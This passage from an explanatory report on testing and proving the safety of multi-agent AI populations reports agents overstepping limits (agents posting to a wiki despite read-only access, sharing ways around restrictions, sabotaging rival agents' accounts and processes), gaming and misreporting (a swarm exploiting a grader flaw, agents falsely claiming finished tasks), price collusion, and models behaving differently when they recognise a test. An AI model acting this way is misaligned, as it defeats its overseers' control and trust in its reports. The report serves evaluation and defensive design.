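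For ten agents and a vote that tolerates three, the number of agents on each model then decides whether the vote survives.

| Agents on each model | Agents lost if one model falls | Does the vote survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | No |
| 5, 5 | 5 | No |
| 4, 3, 3 | 4 | No |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | Yes |

The company needs at least four models, with no more than three agents on any of them. This is the rule n ≥ 3f + 1 again, with models in place of agents. To survive attacks on two models at once, it could use seven models with one vote each. Even the arrangement in the last row cannot tolerate any other fault, such as the breakdown of an agent on a different model.

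Agents can share more than a model. Four different models may all approve the same bad payment if they read the same false entry in the supplier record. Anderson warns that a web page or code repository used by many agents could make them misbehave together even if they exchange no messages, and recommends monitors from a different model family. The company would have to repeat the count for every source, tool and set of instructions that its agents share.

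The gateway's spending limit still holds, because it does not depend on the agents behaving well. Correlated failure matters most for decisions the company leaves to the agents, such as whether an invoice is genuine.

### Measuring how far diversity helps

The most useful missing experiment would compare models that fail equally often but were trained differently, as Bhardwaj and colleagues propose. If some pairs then failed together more often than others, the difference could not be due to one model being weaker. The experiment should use many models from each vendor and give every pair the same tasks. It should also include current frontier models, because the main results come from mid-sized ones.

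Attack tests would check the fault bound more directly. Testers could develop hostile messages against one model and record how many of the company's other agents those messages also compromise. They should then look for messages that work on all the models, since an adversary would. Repeating the test on copies of one model with different instructions and tools would show whether the company must count every copy as compromised. The largest number of agents that a single attack compromises is the figure to compare with f.

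Researchers could separate collusion from shared tendencies by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a shared communication channel. If just as many agents misbehave without the channel, closing it will not solve the problem.

Such experiments can show that diversity helps, but they cannot prove extreme reliability. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of forged invoices get past both reviewers, the company needs about 1,200 tests without a joint failure. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a billion do, it would need about three billion. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

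## Whether testing the whole population is enough

The company could run all ten purchasing agents together on realistic orders and check what they buy, instead of reasoning about individual agents, models and vendors. This end-to-end testing needs a requirement for the whole population, such as a spending limit of 1,000, but no contract for any single agent. That makes it attractive for language models, whose behaviour nobody can specify in full.

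Testing can also reveal channels that a proof left out. In June 2026, OpenAI agents on a web-lookup task had permission to read the internet but not to write to it. According to Clark, they found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they left about 18,000 messages sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. A proof that assumed read-only access would not have covered those messages. Running the agents on the real internet and watching their traffic could have revealed them.

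### Robots in a cloakroom

Testers can combine several kinds of evidence. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies five robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. Each robot wanders at random until it finds a loaded platform, lifts it and carries it to a deposit area. No robot may enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may be in the half-metre buffer around that zone. The researchers chose requirements like these because nobody could predict from one robot's program whether the swarm would meet them.

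They call their method corroborative, because it compares evidence from four levels:

| Level | Amount of evidence | Result for the fire exit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 runs of 200 seconds | Robots entered the zone |
| Detailed physical simulation | 10 runs of 200 seconds | A robot was in the zone for 46 seconds per run on average |
| Real robots | 5 runs of 200 seconds | A robot was in the zone for 73 seconds per run on average |
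| Formal models | About 55 properties | The model checker found violations |

All four levels showed that the robots block the exit, which gave the designers good reason to make changes. The severity of the blocking varied more between levels. Two or more real robots were in the buffer for 44 seconds per run, four times as long as in the detailed simulation.

The formal models also added less independent evidence than they appear to in the table. A model checker searches every run of a model, but Abeywickrama and colleagues filled in these models with averages from the simulations. In the model based on the detailed simulation, a robot was in the exit zone for 46 of 200 time steps, which reproduces the simulation's 46 seconds.

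Tests on real robots can miss events too. The cameras sometimes lost sight of the robots, once for 22.8 seconds, and a robot could have crossed the zone in that time without being recorded. The tests also included no adversarial robots.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

The cloakroom tests found a failure, so a few runs were enough. It takes far more runs to show that failures are rare. Suppose a population fails in a share p of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that N of them all succeed is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This drops to 5% when pN is about 3. After N runs without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that:

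*p ≤ 3/N.*

The rule is slightly too pessimistic for small N, so the table gives exact values.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

The first three rows use the run counts from the cloakroom study. Even if the real robots had never blocked the exit in their five runs, they might still block it in almost half of future runs.

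Three million runs of ten minutes each would take 57 years one after another, or three weeks on 1,000 copies of the whole system. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. If the company changes a model or an instruction, it has to start counting again.

Butler and Finelli based their conclusion about life-critical software on arithmetic of this kind. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 days without failing should expect only about even odds of another 1,000 failure-free days. They also concluded that combining tests with other evidence helps, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

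N is the number of runs of the whole population. If fifty agents share a message board for a day, one bad message can affect them all, so that day counts as one run, not fifty.

Some requirements are hard to test at any swarm size. In the simple cloakroom simulation, robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working. Abeywickrama and colleagues worried that the robots might dodge one another forever, but no 200-second run can show that. Secrecy is hard to test because a tester has to compare runs with different secrets.

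### Choices that sampling misses

An adversary makes the numbers much worse. If five of fifty members are adversarial, there are 2,118,760 possible memberships:

*50! / (5! × 45!) = 2,118,760.*

Suppose only one of these sets is dangerous, perhaps because its five members together hold all the keys to an account. A tester who picks a set at random for each run needs about 6.3 million runs for a 95% chance of testing the dangerous one at least once.

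Symmetry can reduce this number. If the fifty members fill five roles, with ten identical members in each, only the number of adversaries in each role matters. That leaves 126 possibilities, few enough for a tester to try them all. Proofs that cover every population size rely on the same idea when they count members instead of tracking each one.

Symmetry does much less to limit what the adversaries can do. If each of the five adversaries sends either "yes" or "no" to each of the 45 honest members, there are 2²²⁵ combinations in a single round, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Language-model agents can send any text, over many rounds.

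The 3/N rule also assumes that test runs resemble real ones, and an adversary has some control over the real ones. Testers can respond by searching for damaging behaviour, as skilled attackers do, instead of sampling at random. A search is much more likely to find a weakness, but if it finds none, no formula can convert that result into a failure rate, because it depends on how good the searchers were.

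Results for one population size may not hold for another either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game together. In larger swarms, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the game, and the drop was steep for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Testing only ten agents would therefore have led to an overestimate of the share for eighty.

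### What tests of agent populations have found

Tests of language-model populations have mostly looked for new kinds of failure. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and wide control of their machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies.

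In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher approved a drastic alternative, it reset its own email client and lost access to its mail. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. A tester who relied on the agents' reports would have recorded those runs as successes.

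Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. They point out that one concrete counterexample proves a vulnerability, whereas showing robustness takes extensive evidence. They also ignored the software's security advice against letting several people use one agent. The study therefore shows what can go wrong in a loosely protected system but does not measure how often a well-protected one fails.

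Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to see how a swarm collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The experiment revealed a failure that nobody was looking for. The agents solved 37 problems properly in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the swarm had false solutions to the other 34.

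Testing one agent alone would have missed much of this. The platform automatically put every accepted proof in the shared library, so agents that browsed it for good methods found the cheats. Each problem closed once an agent's answer was accepted, so honest agents ran out of problems while they were still working. The five agents that cheated after hesitating did so under this pressure. Some agents saw false proofs accepted and decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Agents that objected used a complaints channel that nobody was monitoring.

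The 100 agents shared one library, so they count as a single run under the 3/N rule. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which is stronger evidence against a fluke than the number of agents.

Anthropic ran more repeated trials. In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Each instruction was harmless on its own. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed their processes.

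The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With 120 runs per model, these percentages are accurate to within about nine points. They come from one scenario, so they don't show how often agents in real companies would fight.

In another test, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A single agent that checks a queue thirty times a second might do little harm, so testing that agent alone could easily miss the problem.

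Anthropic also ran a test in which an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An adversary would do better to tell the truth until a lie could cause the most damage than to lie at a fixed rate.

### Comparing runs with and without interaction

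A population may fail for reasons unrelated to how its members interact. Suppose each purchasing agent, working alone, pays 4% of the forged invoices it receives. If ten separate agents each receive one, and their mistakes are independent, at least one agent pays in 34% of cases (1 − 0.96¹⁰). A tester who sees ten connected agents fail in 34% of runs should therefore compare them with ten agents that cannot communicate, which would fail just as often. Comparing them with a single agent, which fails only 4% of the time, could lead the tester to wrongly blame the agents' conversations.

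Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation studies to see how many made such comparisons. Of the 21 that examined failures a single agent could also have, only six ran the test with a single agent. Of the 36 that examined failures with no single-agent equivalent, such as collusion, 12 kept the group and varied the relation between its members. Some studies examined both kinds of failure. The studies without these comparisons may have found real failures, but they do not show whether interaction caused or worsened them.

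The studies also measured success in different ways, and even the thirteen that calculated an attack success rate did not all count the same thing. This matters for a fault bound. Suppose one attack always turns six of the ten purchasing agents, and another turns all ten in 60% of runs and none in the rest. Both turn 60% of agents on average, but the first always defeats a vote that tolerates three bad agents, while the second defeats it in 60% of runs. Only 18 of the 44 studies stated exactly how many agents took part, so the results often cannot be compared with a bound of f out of n.

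Some of Anthropic's experiments do include a useful comparison.

| Task | Agents interacting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options when each of four agents knows different facts | Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time, and other models 17% to 36% | One agent with all the facts was right almost every time |
| Set prices as one of three to eight competing sellers | With a private channel, agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round | Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through public listings |
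| Find security flaws in 15 software projects | 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens | Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens |

In the first task, the agents could make the right choice when they had all the facts, so splitting those facts among a group caused the errors. The pricing result is more surprising because the agents coordinated without a private channel. A company that found its agents colluding over such a channel might close it and wrongly think it had solved the problem.

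The large apparent benefit from cooperation in the third comparison is misleading because the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the swarm's findings lay elsewhere. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. A fair test would give both groups the same search area.

Even in a well-designed comparison, a tester needs nearly 900 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 12% and 8%. Five or ten runs can reveal a severe problem, but they can't show that a new way of connecting the agents is slightly safer.

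### Agents that recognise a test

All these numbers apply to real use only if agents behave there as they do in tests. Language models can often tell tests from real use. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and others from real use, and asking which were which. A model's score is how often it ranks a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

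Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it concludes that a simulation has no real victims. Their experiment asked models directly whether they were being tested, so it measures how well models can recognise a test, not how often they think about being tested or act on it.

The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The post describes a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and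 peralice calls the findings very tentative.

On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Newer models may behave differently.

In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

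If the company's agents behave as Fable 5.2 did on peralice's task, tests that they recognise as tests would understate the real rate of misconduct by a factor of about five. Adding more test runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

A population may be more likely than a single agent to notice a test, because any member that notices can tell the others. If each of fifty agents has a 5% chance of recognising a test, independently of the others, at least one will recognise it 92% of the time. Agents can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. In Google DeepMind's experiment, one agent that objected to the cheating guessed that it was in an alignment test, although the researchers had not set out to run one.

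Testers can check whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test by repeating each test with and without obvious signs that it is one, as peralice did. If behaviour changes, the results depend on recognition. If it doesn't, the agents may still have noticed subtler signs in both versions. Comparing test records with records of real use is a stronger check, but it is only possible once the agents are in use. An adversarial member's owner may also tell it when the tests will take place.

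### What to prove and what to test

A proof about the payment gateway avoids these difficulties because it covers every request that any agent could make, whether or not the agents know about a test and whichever of them are adversarial. But the proof depends on assumptions about the world outside the gateway, and the company should test those.

For the spending limit, engineers can prove that the gateway never approves more than 1,000 in total. Testers can then try to bypass the gateway, or send it two payments at the same instant on the real hardware. For the vote, engineers can prove that nobody gets paid without seven approvals, and testers can measure how many agents a single forged invoice can fool. Installing a new language model invalidates the results of the forged-invoice test but not the gateway proof.

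Failed tests also show which assumptions to correct. After an incident like the messages on the German wiki, an engineer would add the new channel to the model of the system and check whether the proof still holds. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a radio beacon at the cloakroom's fire exit and having the robots avoid it. A designer could try to prove that any robot that detects the beacon turns back in time, and test how reliably real robots detect it.

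### When testing is enough

Testers can try every case for some systems. Suppose ordinary code counts one signed yes-or-no vote from each of the ten purchasing agents, and at most three agents are adversarial. There are 176 possible sets of adversaries and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of votes, so a computer can check all 180,224 combinations in moments. If the code's result depends on nothing else, this exhaustive test is a proof. Exhaustive testing works here because the code reduces everything an agent might do to a single yes or no.

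Sampling is enough, without a proof, when nobody is trying to cause the failure and the company can tolerate it fairly often. If the company accepts late deliveries on up to 1% of orders, about 300 independent test orders with no late delivery give 95% confidence that the rate is within that limit, provided that the test orders resemble real ones.

If the population may include adversaries, the company would need evidence that its testers find the weaknesses that matter. It could secretly plant weaknesses, such as an unlisted route to the bank account or an agent that approves any invoice containing a certain phrase. If it plants 30 and the testers find them all, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that they would miss no more than about 10% of similar ones. The planted weaknesses have to be as varied and well hidden as those an attacker would use, which is hard to guarantee.

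The company can also check its tests against real use. Suppose tests indicate that at most 1% of runs fail, and the company then records 10,000 real runs. If far more than 100 of them fail, the tests did not represent real use, and the company should not rely on the same tests for its next system. If the tests keep predicting correctly across many systems and model changes, that would be good evidence that they are enough for ordinary failures, but much weaker evidence that they are enough for attackers who have not yet tried.
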